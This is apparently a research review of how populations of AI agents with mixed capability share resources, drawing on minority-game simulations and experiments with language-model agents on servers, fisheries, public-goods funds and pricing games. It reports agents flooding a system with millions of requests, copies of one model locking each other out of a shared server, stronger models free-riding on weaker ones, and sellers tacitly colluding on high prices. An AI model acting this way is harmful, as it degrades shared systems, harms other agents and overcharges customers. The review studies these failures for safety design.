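Large-memory agents won more than half the time on average once there were more than about 45 small-memory agents. No group can win that often in a uniform population. But when there were more than 60 small-memory agents, they won as often as they would have among themselves, so the large-memory agents weren't exploiting them. A single small-memory agent among 100 large-memory ones won as often as the average large-memory agent.

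Johnson and Hui caution that the minority game is a limited model of real systems. Its agents succeed only by being in the minority at that moment, which isn't how an investor would define winning. They also know only the public result, whereas AI agents can often send each other messages. The game fixes capacity at just under half the population, the level at which the ranking of Johnson's language-model populations reversed. Results at that level may not hold when resources are much scarcer or more plentiful.

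### Differences other than memory

Agents can avoid crowding without differing in ability. In *Dynamical Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao study a version of the game in which each agent starts with random preferences among its strategies, so two agents with the same strategies may switch between them at different times. They found that this alone reduced the harmful crowding. A developer could try something similar by giving copies of one model different starting instructions, which would be much easier than maintaining several levels of capability.

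Jefferies, Hart and colleagues, in *Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies*, varied how reliably agents use what they know. All their agents had the same memory and two strategies each. A share q of them played the worse of their two strategies with probability θ, which ranged from 0 to ½, and the others always played the better one. To a good approximation, the fluctuations came to

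σ = (1 − 2qθ)σ₀

where σ₀ is the level when nobody makes such deliberate errors. If 20% of agents choose between their strategies at random (θ = ½), fluctuations fall by 20%. Small numbers of erratic agents may not be enough. Suppose σ₀ is twice the level that coin-tossing would produce. Then at least half the agents must be erratic before the group can match coin-tossing, however erratic each of them is.

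Fluctuations keep falling as q rises, and they are lowest when every agent is erratic. An erratic agent often picks its worse strategy, which makes it less capable in an obvious sense, so a study without an all-weak population for comparison could mistake this result for another argument for mixing.

### One stronger agent among many weaker ones

In *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, Wakeling and Bak (2001) ran the minority game with small neural networks in place of fixed strategies. Each network receives the most recent results and picks a side. If it loses, the connections it used become weaker, and if it wins, nothing changes. In one population, 250 networks received the last two results and one received the last three. That one picked the winning side about 99.8% of the time.

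It could do this because the others had become so predictable. Suppose a share x of the agents was in the minority the last time a particular history came up. When it comes up again, those agents repeat their choice, because it worked. The rest choose afresh, and about half of them switch. The side that won last time now holds x + (1 − x)/2 of the agents, and the new minority consists of those who lost and stayed put:

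next x = (1 − x)/2

If the agents start evenly split, the minority's share goes from 50% to 25%, 37.5%, 31.25% and so on, and settles at one third. Although each agent learns sensibly from its own mistakes, about two thirds of them then lose each round, compared with only slightly more than half if they had learned nothing and chosen at random.

The lone agent's success depended on several conditions, one of which was that it had few equals. When Wakeling and Bak spread 251 agents evenly over memory lengths from 1 to 8, agents with longer memories did better, but none won even half the time. Agents at all eight capability levels would have done better by tossing coins. Even the roughly 30 agents with the longest memory did poorly, because they crowded one another.

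The agent also needed enough processing capacity to use its extra information. When Wakeling and Bak put one agent with a memory of 8 among 250 with a memory of 4, it failed to beat a coin toss. A memory of 4 produces 16 possible histories, and a memory of 8 produces 256. Each network had 48 neurons in its middle layer, enough to learn separate responses to 16 histories but far too few for 256. Wakeling and Bak then tried an agent with a memory of 5 and varied its middle layer from 64 to 256 neurons. Its success depended heavily on the number of neurons, and they concluded that one extra step of memory is sufficient if the network is large enough to use it. Memory is therefore only a rough guide to ability in this model, as parameter count is for language models.

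The remaining condition was that the weaker agents were all alike. When their memories differ, the stronger agent has to predict how strongly each group will lean as well as which way, and its success falls sharply. In one such game with 246 agents whose memories ranged from 1 to 3, five stronger agents with memories from 4 to 8 barely did better than chance.

That protection weakened when the agents learned more thoroughly. In a second version of the game, a losing agent kept adjusting its connections until it would have made the right choice. All agents with the same memory then responded identically to any history they had seen before. Several of the stronger agents did well, and the weaker groups won much less often. Making each weak agent a better learner could therefore make all of them easier to exploit.

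For a safety policy, the most worrying case in these experiments is a population with one slightly better agent among hundreds of identical ones. A ward with nine copies of a small model and one marginally better model would resemble this case. Making the weak agents more varied would probably protect them better than adding more of the stronger agents, although the stronger agents would then start to crowd each other too.

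The amount of crowding also depends on how agents learn. Wakeling and Bak contrast their results with earlier simulations by Metzler, Kinzel and Kanter, who used perceptrons, a different kind of simple network. In a uniform population of perceptrons, agents eventually won about half the time, and the group did better than it would have by choosing at random. Equal ability therefore doesn't by itself cause crowding, and experiments on language models are needed to find out whether equally capable ones crowd on a shared resource.

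### When strong agents make up for weak ones

In economics, *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) examines whether sophisticated agents, who forecast well, or naive agents, who don't, have more influence on the outcome when both are present. The answer depends on how other agents' choices affect the value of one's own. When a choice becomes less attractive as more agents make it, such as taking a particular road, sophisticated agents have a disproportionate influence because they can foresee what naive agents will overdo and do less of it themselves.

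Suppose 100 agents share a resource that can serve 60, and every naive agent tries to use it every time. With 30 naive agents, 30 of the 70 sophisticated agents can also use the resource before it is full. With 55 naive agents, only 5 sophisticated agents can. The sophisticated agents can prevent overload as long as there are no more than 60 naive agents, so the population needs at least 40 sophisticated agents that are able to stay away. With only 39, the 61 naive agents overload the resource even if every sophisticated agent stays away.

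The sophisticated agents lose out by staying away. In a population with 60 naive and 40 sophisticated agents, the naive ones get every place. In the ward, the better devices would wait while the worse ones transmit, which prevents overload but may delay the most important alerts. The result also holds only if the sophisticated agents are able to stay away, and a ventilator with an urgent alarm can't give up its turn just because simpler devices have filled the channel.

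The sophisticated agents also have to agree on which of them will go, and they can't settle this by forecasting alone if they all make the same forecast. With 50 naive and 50 sophisticated agents, 10 of the sophisticated agents should go. If each decides independently and goes with a probability of 20%, 10 will go on average, but the resource will overload in about 42% of rounds. Lowering the probability to 10% reduces this to about 1% but leaves five places empty on average.

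The result also depends heavily on the naive agents all making the same mistake. If all 100 agents were naive but each tossed a coin to decide whether to go, more than 60 would show up in only about 2% of rounds. A population of weak agents may therefore need no strong ones if the weak agents' errors are independent.

The result reverses when a choice becomes more attractive as more agents make it, which economists call strategic complementarity. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) found in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* that naive agents then have the disproportionate influence. Suppose 100 agents share a service that works only if at least 60 of them stay connected, and that agents are worse off staying connected to a failed service than leaving it. If 41 naive agents leave because of a false alarm, only 59 remain. Each sophisticated agent can tell that the alarm was false but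 can also see that the service will fail, so it leaves too, which amplifies the mistake.

With the same 41 naive agents, the crowded resource would have worked well. This suggests that a few strong agents can help protect a mostly weak population from overload, provided enough of them have room to hold back. They can't be expected to help with runs, mass withdrawals and similar failures, in which the sensible response to other agents' mistakes is to copy them. Pricing often works the same way, because a seller usually has more reason to charge a high price when its competitors do.

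### When the mix itself is unstable

The models so far fix the shares of strong and weak agents. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) instead lets agents choose their own level based on what has recently been profitable. Its main example is a market in which producers, like farmers at planting time, must decide how much to supply before they know the price. They can pay for an accurate forecast or use the free, naive one, which assumes that last season's price will return.

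A simplified calculation shows why the mix matters. Let d be the distance of the price from its equilibrium level and a the share of farmers with accurate forecasts. Suppose supply responds twice as strongly to the expected price as demand does to the actual price. The accurate farmers plan for the coming price and the naive ones for the last price. Setting supply equal to demand gives

next d = −[2(1 − a)/(1 + 2a)] d

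If all farmers are naive (a = 0), each deviation is twice the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign. A high price leads to overplanting and then a price that is much too low, which leads to underplanting. If half the farmers forecast accurately (a = 50%), each deviation is half the size of the previous one and the price settles. Deviations shrink only if a is above 25%.

A minority of capable agents is enough to stabilize the whole market, which seems to favour mixing, but the stability does not last. Once prices have settled, last season's price predicts the next one almost perfectly, so paying for a better forecast wastes money. Farmers switch to the free forecast, the share using the accurate one drops below 25%, and the swings return. Large swings make accuracy worth paying for again, so farmers switch back. Brock and Hommes show that when agents respond strongly to differences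 in past performance, prices can become chaotic, never settling into a repeating pattern. An earlier version, *Rational Routes to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1995), finds similar behaviour whenever agents choose between at least one forecasting method that pushes the market towards its equilibrium and at least one that pushes it away.

The instability arises only if the market is unstable when everyone uses the cheap forecast, the accurate forecast costs more, and agents switch readily. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, also attribute the erratic prices to strong pressure to switch to the more profitable method. If agents switch slowly, the market may reach a lasting mix of the two forecasts.

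Companies that choose between large and small AI models are in a similar position. Large models cost more, and a company will notice that cost before it notices its own small contribution to a stable system. After a long stable period, paying for large models may seem pointless, even if the stability depended on them. Hendrycks's argument about selection suggests that a mix will drift towards all strong models because firms copy whatever performs best. In the farmers' market example, cost can push in the other direction, and the two pressures together can keep the shares changing. A rule that kept the accurate share above 25% would prevent the swings in that example, but every farmer would prefer that someone else pay for it.

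### Weak agents in large numbers

All of these models hold the number of agents constant. The October 2026 model in *Ecology of AI Agents* lets it vary, and its critical size for cooperating agents results from how gains and losses scale. If agents work alone, doubling their number doubles both gains and losses, so size does not affect whether the population grows or shrinks. If they cooperate, a larger group is more likely to succeed but loses the same fraction of its members in each period, so a large group of weak agents can grow where a small one would die out.

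Ecologists say a population has a strong Allee effect if it declines when it is below a critical size and grows when it is above it. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone, and later research identified species with such a threshold. In the AI model, the threshold is lower for more capable agents. Making all agents more capable would therefore lower it, which counts in favour of keeping many agents weak. But the weaker population is contained only while it stays below its own, higher threshold, and weak agents are the cheapest for companies to deploy in bulk.

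The model can't show whether a mix is safer than a uniform population with the same average ability, because it keeps the proportions of different agents constant as the population grows and uses an average over all of them. Its threshold would change if defenders found large groups more easily, if resources ran short, or if the agents spent much of their effort coordinating. Weak agents may well be worse at coordinating, so their threshold could be higher than the model's estimate.

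Models this simple are most useful for testing general claims, since a single worked case can refute one. The 1999 simulations refute the claim that adding less capable agents must make a group perform worse, and the population model refutes the claim that agents too weak to spread in small numbers can't spread in large ones. The models can't be used to estimate how large either effect is among real AI systems. Wakeling and Bak liken the difference between their networks and the human brain to that between a paper aeroplane and a jumbo jet, and a table of 64 responses is also far simpler than a language model. There are also few measurements from which to estimate a real threshold. *Ecology of AI Agents* points out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while the company's published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

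## Experiments on shared resources and common goods

The simulated agents in the minority game crowd together because they draw their strategies from the same small set. Language models have no such set, so only experiments can show whether they crowd together and whether a mix of strong and weak models does so less. Researchers have run these experiments on two kinds of shared good. One is a shared resource, such as the ward's wireless channel, which overloads when too many agents act at once. The other is a common good, such as a fishery or a joint fund, which fails when too few agents hold back or contribute.

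### The El Farol problem and its baseline

Most overload experiments start from Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, a puzzle about a crowded bar. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes a version in which people can't consult one another and have only past attendance to guide them. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is crowded.

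Mori and Johnson told each of their agents how many agents there were (N) and how many units were available (C). An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. As a baseline, they calculated what would happen if every agent made requests independently with probability C/N, which makes average demand equal to capacity. For four agents and two units this is a fair coin, which gives the 31.25% reference rate. For three agents and one unit, the coin should come up "request" only one time in three, and overload requires at least two requests:

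P(overload) = 1 − (2/3)³ − 3(1/3)(2/3)² = 7/27 ≈ 25.9%

If each of the three agents flipped a fair coin to decide whether to use the single unit, they would overload it in half of all rounds, so the coin's odds have to be set according to the capacity.

Mori and Johnson carried out 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, and the language models mostly did worse than the coins, including both the larger ones (72.5% overload with four agents and two units) and the smaller ones (53.8%). A formula shows how similar reasoning could have this effect. If p is the probability that an agent makes a request and ρ is the correlation between any two agents, the variance of demand is

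Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Among four agents, a correlation of one third would double the variance.

The larger models must also have requested too much on average, because correlation alone can't explain an overload rate of 72.5%. Each overload takes at least three requests, so that rate implies an average demand of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2 requests per round, which exceeds the capacity of two. If average demand had only matched capacity, the four agents could have overloaded the resource in at most two thirds of rounds, however correlated their requests were.

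Mori and Johnson also sorted their 154 agents by behaviour. Nearly half made requests in about 85% of rounds and rarely got a unit. A quarter made requests in only 20% of rounds, and their longest spell without a unit lasted 73.5 rounds on average. In a hospital ward, a device that behaved like this would be useless without triggering an overload alarm. The remaining agents made requests in 59% of rounds and did best. This last group is hard to reconcile with the headline result, because it includes 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent experiments with large models, yet its members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If those experiments produced the 72.5% figure, their agents must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average.

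Mori and Johnson warn about uncontrolled factors, including the personality prompts and the way they added randomness to the agents' choices. The study therefore gives a tentative reason to worry about uniform scaling, but it has no mixed population for comparison.

Letting agents communicate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) placed communicating agents in a simulated space around the bar. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above capacity.

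### Seven small models and the crossover

Johnson designed his experiment to resemble devices that run small models offline. His seven agents used models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and competed for between one and six units.

In every round, each model reads a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A program adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to numbers no greater than the capacity. The total, f, is the model's forecast that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition, d, which determines how far it trusts the forecast:

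P(request) = d·f + (1 − d)(1 − f)

An agent with d = 1 follows its model, one with d = 0 does the opposite, and one with d = ½ ignores it and tosses a fair coin.

Johnson compared five set-ups:

- Identical agents make independent requests with probability C/N.
- Identical models learn by adjusting their dispositions.
- Different models follow their forecasts without learning.
- Different models learn.
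- Different models learn and can also sense and join groups of agents with similar dispositions.

He calculated the results for the two set-ups with identical agents and simulated the other three for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds.

With one to three units of capacity, the independent agents overloaded the resource least often and the identical learners most often. Different models that learned also overloaded it often, though sensing groups helped. With four or more units, different models that learned had almost no overload, and sensing groups increased it slightly. The crossover at about one unit for every two agents appeared again with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, sensing groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity-to-population ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

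Johnson concludes that diversity combined with learning raises overload when a resource is scarce and lowers it when the resource is plentiful. He recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, and diverse models that learn if there are five stations. His conclusion about scarcity depends on using independent agents as the baseline. Diverse models that learned did better than identical models that learned, even when the resource was scarce, so diversity seems to have limited the damage from learning.

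The formula for requests suggests a simple reason for the crossover. Johnson spread the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so they add up to 3.5. If all seven models make the same forecast, expected demand is

3.5f + 3.5(1 − f) = 3.5

whatever the forecast is. Three units will then usually be too few and four will usually be enough. Learning changes the dispositions later, but Johnson reports that demand in the groups with sensing stayed at around three to four even when more units were available. The crossover may therefore owe more to the dispositions he chose than to anything about language models. It also appeared when he set the starting dispositions at random, but random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would average one half too.

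Johnson's own explanation is that demand swings less when a herd splits into smaller groups. A group of n agents that always act together adds an amount proportional to n² to the variance of demand. Agents that could sense one another usually split into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. A single herd of seven gives 7² = 49, and seven independent agents give 7.

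However, smaller swings don't always mean fewer overloads. The table shows a calculation for seven agents and two units. Every group makes requests independently with probability 2/7, so average demand equals capacity.

| Grouping | Sum of squares | Rounds overloaded | Average excess demand per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent agents | 7 | 32% | 0.46 units |
| Groups of three, three and one | 19 | 49% | 0.87 units |
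| One herd of seven | 49 | 29% | 1.43 units |

The single herd overloads the resource least often, but each overload exceeds capacity by five units. The sums of squares therefore reflect how severe overloads are better than how often they occur, and Johnson measured how often they occur.

His figures for individual success also need careful interpretation. With only one unit available, agents that tended to follow their forecasts "won" 84% of the time, while the system overloaded in about 92% of rounds. An agent also scores by holding back during an overload, so most of those wins can't have involved getting the unit, and the win rate doesn't show that strong agents exploited weak ones.

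None of this tests a wide mix of capability. The models differ in family and disposition, but the largest has only about three times as many parameters as the smallest, and all of them are very weak by current standards. Disposition seems to have mattered more than family, since the smaller OPT model joined the Pythia models instead of the larger OPT model. Johnson lists very large populations that mix model generations as untested.

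### Strong and weak models in one population

The small pilot in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Eleven agents played the minority game, each running either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All had the same prompt and saw the last three winning sides. Only the number of Pro agents changed, from none to all eleven, so the developer and group size stayed constant.

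Volatility measures crowding. It is the variance of the gap between the two sides, divided by the number of agents, and it equals 1 if everyone tosses a coin. The number of winners per round in the table is calculated from the average payoffs, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Volatility | Winners per round | Pro's average payoff minus Flash-Lite's |
|---|---|---|---|
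| 0 | 1.00 | 4.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.89 | 4.2 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 4.2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 4.1 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 3.8 | −0.33 |
| 11 | 2.59 | 3.3 | – |

Eleven agents choosing by coin toss would also produce about 4.1 winners per round, so the all-Flash-Lite population did about as well as chance. The all-Pro population did much worse. The mix of one Pro agent and ten Flash-Lite agents had the lowest volatility, but its improvement over the all-Flash-Lite population was about a tenth of a winner per round, based on three runs with 50 counted rounds each. The pilot gives clear grounds for concern about making every agent more capable, but very little reason to prefer a mix to all-Flash-Lite agents.

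To explain the pattern, Chong and colleagues suppose that each Flash-Lite agent leans towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and that each Pro agent picks the opposite side with probability q. When only a few Pro agents are present, they are in the minority and win. Their pull cancels that of the weaker agents when their share of the population reaches

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

The experiment gave estimates of 0.039 for ε and 0.737 for q, which put the threshold at 14%, between one and two agents out of eleven. Beyond that point, the Pro agents do well only if some of them deliberately take the other side. Six Pro agents should beat the Flash-Lite agents by 0.36 points per round if they spread out as well as possible, and lose by 0.30 if they ignore one another. In the experiment they lost by 0.33, close to the prediction for agents that ignore one another.

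The Pro agents may not have been responding to the other agents' behavior. A habit they all shared, unrelated to what the weaker agents did, would produce almost the same loss, because six of eleven agents making the same choice are always a majority. The pilot also doesn't separate the effect of being strong from the effect of being copies of one predictable model. Chong and colleagues attribute the loss to sharing a model and suggest testing a group of middle-capability copies. Testing a population of several different strong models would also be useful.

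They also gave every agent a private random number each round, without telling it how to use the number. Volatility in the all-Flash-Lite population fell to 0.67, lower than in any mixed population without the numbers. With six Pro agents it fell from 1.60 to 1.06, although that figure comes from a single run. Random numbers take almost no resources to provide, so on this evidence they would be a better first step than replacing some of the models.

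In the 1999 simulations, the all-strong population came close to the best mix and the all-weak one did badly. With the Gemini models, the result was reversed. The 1999 agents with longer memories had more strategies to choose from and so crowded less, whereas the Gemini Pro agents were more predictable than the Flash-Lite ones. Which uniform population is safer may therefore depend on whether extra capability makes a particular model's agents choose more alike or less alike.

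### When agents leave capacity unused

When agents crowd onto one resource, they can leave capacity unused elsewhere as well as overload that resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents each submit one job to one of two simulated servers before a deadline. One server had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

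In one version, nine agents had one round left. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other server two, so at most eight jobs could finish. After the agents saw a record of a successful job on the recovered server, four of the five models sent all or nearly all valid requests there. About six jobs finished, and the other server was almost idle. If each agent had independently chosen the recovered server with a probability of 74%, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished.

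Ezaki and colleagues tested only uniform groups, but the agents couldn't see who else was in their group, so the results allow a rough calculation for mixed ones. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 and its much more capable Opus 5.5 both sent all their valid requests to the recovered server, so a group that combined them would presumably have left the other server idle too. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 68% of its requests to the other server. Six Haiku agents and three Gemini agents would have completed about 7.7 jobs on average, more than a group of either model alone. Both models are small, so the improvement would come from combining models from different makers that tend to choose different servers, not from a capability gap.

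Differences in information had a similar effect. When each agent in a group received a different number, again without instructions on how to use it, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00, and Gemini completed 7.25 instead of 5.04. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol completed only 5.12. The same set of numbers appeared in both conditions, so the benefit came from the differences within each group. The numbers did not change Haiku's behavior, and it still chose the recovered server every time.

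Agents that all picked the recovered server also lost nothing when there was slack, either because only six jobs were waiting or because another round remained.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a far more extreme overload. Agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

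In the El Farol problem an agent can make only one request per round, so the number of agents limits demand, but it didn't in this experiment. A single program making 30 requests a second would reach 2.4 million in less than a day. If even a few agents behaved this way, a mix of capability levels would do little against this kind of overload, while a limit on requests per agent would address it directly. The agents in this experiment were copies of one model, and Anthropic gives no comparison with weaker or mixed groups.

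Anthropic also studied a conflict over a shared server. Three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon treated one another as opponents, interfered with each other's work and often locked each other out. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model in the comparison, 98% of the conflicts ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

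This is evidence against assuming that weaker agents are safer, but only for groups in which all agents are copies of each other. Anthropic adds that the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so a strong agent among weak ones might win. Different goals made collusion harder in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but on the shared server, incompatible goals caused the harmful conflict.

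### Fisheries and weak members

Agents sharing an overcrowded channel benefit from behaving differently from one another, but a common good usually requires all of them to show the same restraint, and one careless agent can ruin it for the others.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, five agents each decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can catch ten tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses. The strong model was DeepSeek-V3 and the weak one was GPT-4o-mini.

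| Group | Months survived, out of 12 | Average catch per agent, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Five strong | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| Four strong, one weak | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| Three strong, two weak | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| Two strong, three weak | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| One strong, four weak | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| Five weak | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Here the all-strong group did best and the all-weak group worst. Five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. A single GPT-4o-mini agent in a group of DeepSeek agents also took too much at first, but it agreed to a limit they proposed. The DeepSeek agents also reduced their own catches when necessary. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, these measures sometimes came too late. The strong agents could make up for a weak one only while enough fish remained, which fits Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument that sophisticated agents can offset naive ones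 if they have room to hold back.

The two models come from different makers, and each result rests on only a few runs. Curvo and colleagues also combined GPT-4o-mini with four copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the same maker. That fishery collapsed after an average of 3.7 months, although a group of five GPT-4 Turbo agents survived the full year. A strong majority therefore will not necessarily correct a weak member.

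Changing the prompt also prevented overfishing, without raising capability. Curvo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Five GPT-4o-mini agents then survived all 12 months with the maximum catch. This suggests that the agents had overfished because they didn't work out the consequences, and that a population made up only of weak models can be safe if its designers work them out for it.

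Much research on this fishery provides no evidence about mixing. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a single model in each team because differences in capability might themselves lead to leadership, deference or exploitation. This is sensible for a study of relationships between agents, but it excludes the effects that matter for a mixed population.

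### Public goods and strong free-riders

In a public-goods game, players can keep their points or contribute them to a fund that grows and is then split equally. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used groups of four and doubled the fund. A player who contributes one point therefore gets only half a point back, although everyone doubles their points if all contribute everything.

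Li and Shirado tested groups of four agents in every combination of GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They ran each combination 100 times, with ten rounds per run. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. Each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings.

In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less. GPT-4o responded by contributing less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from about 57.5% to below 50%, so the cautious players had more influence than the generous ones. The mix was safer than the all-strong group but less safe than the all-weak group, and its stronger members also exploited the weaker ones.

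The capability gap may not have caused this. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of single-round games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when Li and Shirado had it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. The effect of reasoning also varied by developer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in all 100 games and its reasoning version in only 2, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 99 games without reasoning and 93 with it. All of these models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

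Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in uniform groups of seven. Agents received 20 tokens per round and could choose to play in a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. The four ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6. For o1-mini, 69% of contributions were five tokens or fewer.

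More reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions, however. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high setting had only one run. Its earnings fell as its contributions rose, possibly because punishment became more common relative to rewards. Each punishment token takes three tokens from its target and uses up one of the punisher's own. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran no mixed groups in these experiments, so their results only help in choosing between uniform populations.

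Results from the fishery and the public-goods games appear to conflict on whether strong agents are safer, plausibly because the games expose different weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini didn't foresee that its catch would empty the lake. The o1 models worked out that a player earns more by letting others contribute, and o1-mini gave this as its reason. A mixed population can include both agents that don't see the danger and agents that see how to profit from it.

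### When one shortfall is enough

Some common goods have a threshold below which contributions are wasted. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up with less than 120 units, a disaster may destroy everything the players have kept. Splitting the 120 units equally would take 2 units from each player per round.

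Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the shared fund's target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left the fund at 118, short of the target. Groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games. If the success rate fell by the same amount with each replacement, a group with one Qwen agent would succeed about 84% of the time, not 37%.

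Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could absorb the same shortfall because they contributed more than their share. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents also let most groups succeed. But the extra contributions reduced payoffs. Groups of six Grok agents always reached the target but lost 80% of the payoff they could have had, averaged across risk levels.

This experiment varies the systems' maker rather than their capability level, but it is still relevant to mixed populations. If every member of a group does only what is necessary, the group fails when one does slightly less, even if all the others are reliable. In a ward with a similar threshold, a designer would have to add spare capacity before replacing any device with a less dependable one.

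Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Within a group, the player who contributes least earns most, because all members share the same success or failure. Copying therefore favours Qwen when the whole population is a single group of six. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected by this copying reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of randomly picked models. In a population of 30 agents that form random groups of six, Gemini prevails instead at moderate and high risk. This change occurs even in populations of seven or eight, because agents can then also copy members of other groups that have done better.

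A larger population doesn't help if the groups also grow. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that copying successful agents tends to produce poor outcomes in large groups. Huynh and colleagues, by contrast, kept six agents in every group and enlarged only the pool they came from. A firm that replaced its agents based on their earnings could therefore get very different results depending on how many agents shared a fund.

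## Experiments on pricing and bargaining

Sellers that all settle on the same high price benefit at their customers' expense, whereas agents that crowd onto the same server or channel get in each other's way. If Drexler is right that unlike systems find it harder to collude, prices should be lower when sellers use different AI models. But the same mix of models could leave some customers with worse deals, because strong agents can exploit weak ones by negotiating slightly better terms each time.

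### How the pricing game measures collusion

In the pricing game, several sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. They can't send each other messages, but they can usually see what the others charged before. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee uses a version with four sellers, in which the quantity that seller i sells depends on everyone's prices:

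q_i = exp[(2 − p_i)/0.25] / (1 + Σ_j exp[(2 − p_j)/0.25])

Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the seller's profit is (p_i − 1)q_i. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which customers choose more often as prices rise.

If each seller picks the best price for itself given the others' prices, all four charge 1.33 and earn 0.0815 each per round. If they act as a single monopoly, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.2011 each. The collusion index shows where the observed profit lies between these two points:

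index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they earned a total of 0.706 per round, or about 0.176 each. The index is (0.176 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.79, which means the sellers captured about 79% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

The index can be low even when prices are high. If all four sellers charged 3.00, so many customers would stay away that each seller would earn only about 0.034, and the index would be −0.40. Customers would be worse off than under a monopoly, so interpreting the index requires looking at the prices too.

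High prices are hard to keep up because each seller can gain by undercutting the rest. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others respond by competing from then on, it loses about 0.12 in every later round. Keppo and colleagues work out when the threat is enough to deter a cut in a market with two sellers. Let g be the one-time gain from undercutting, L the loss in each later round, and ρ the probability that the other seller notices the cut. Keeping the price high pays if the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit, relative to this round's, is at least

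g / (g + ρL)

With Lee's figures, the threshold is 54% if sellers always notice a price cut. It rises to 82% if they notice only one cut in four, so only very patient sellers would keep prices up.

The formula includes patience and information but not ability. A small model that has the same goal and sees the same prices as a large one has the same incentive to keep its price high. Ability matters only if the small model can't recognize this incentive or can't find a price that the other seller will accept.

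### Large and small models as competing sellers

In the most direct test of capability, Keppo and colleagues set 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, against each other, so the maker stayed constant. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

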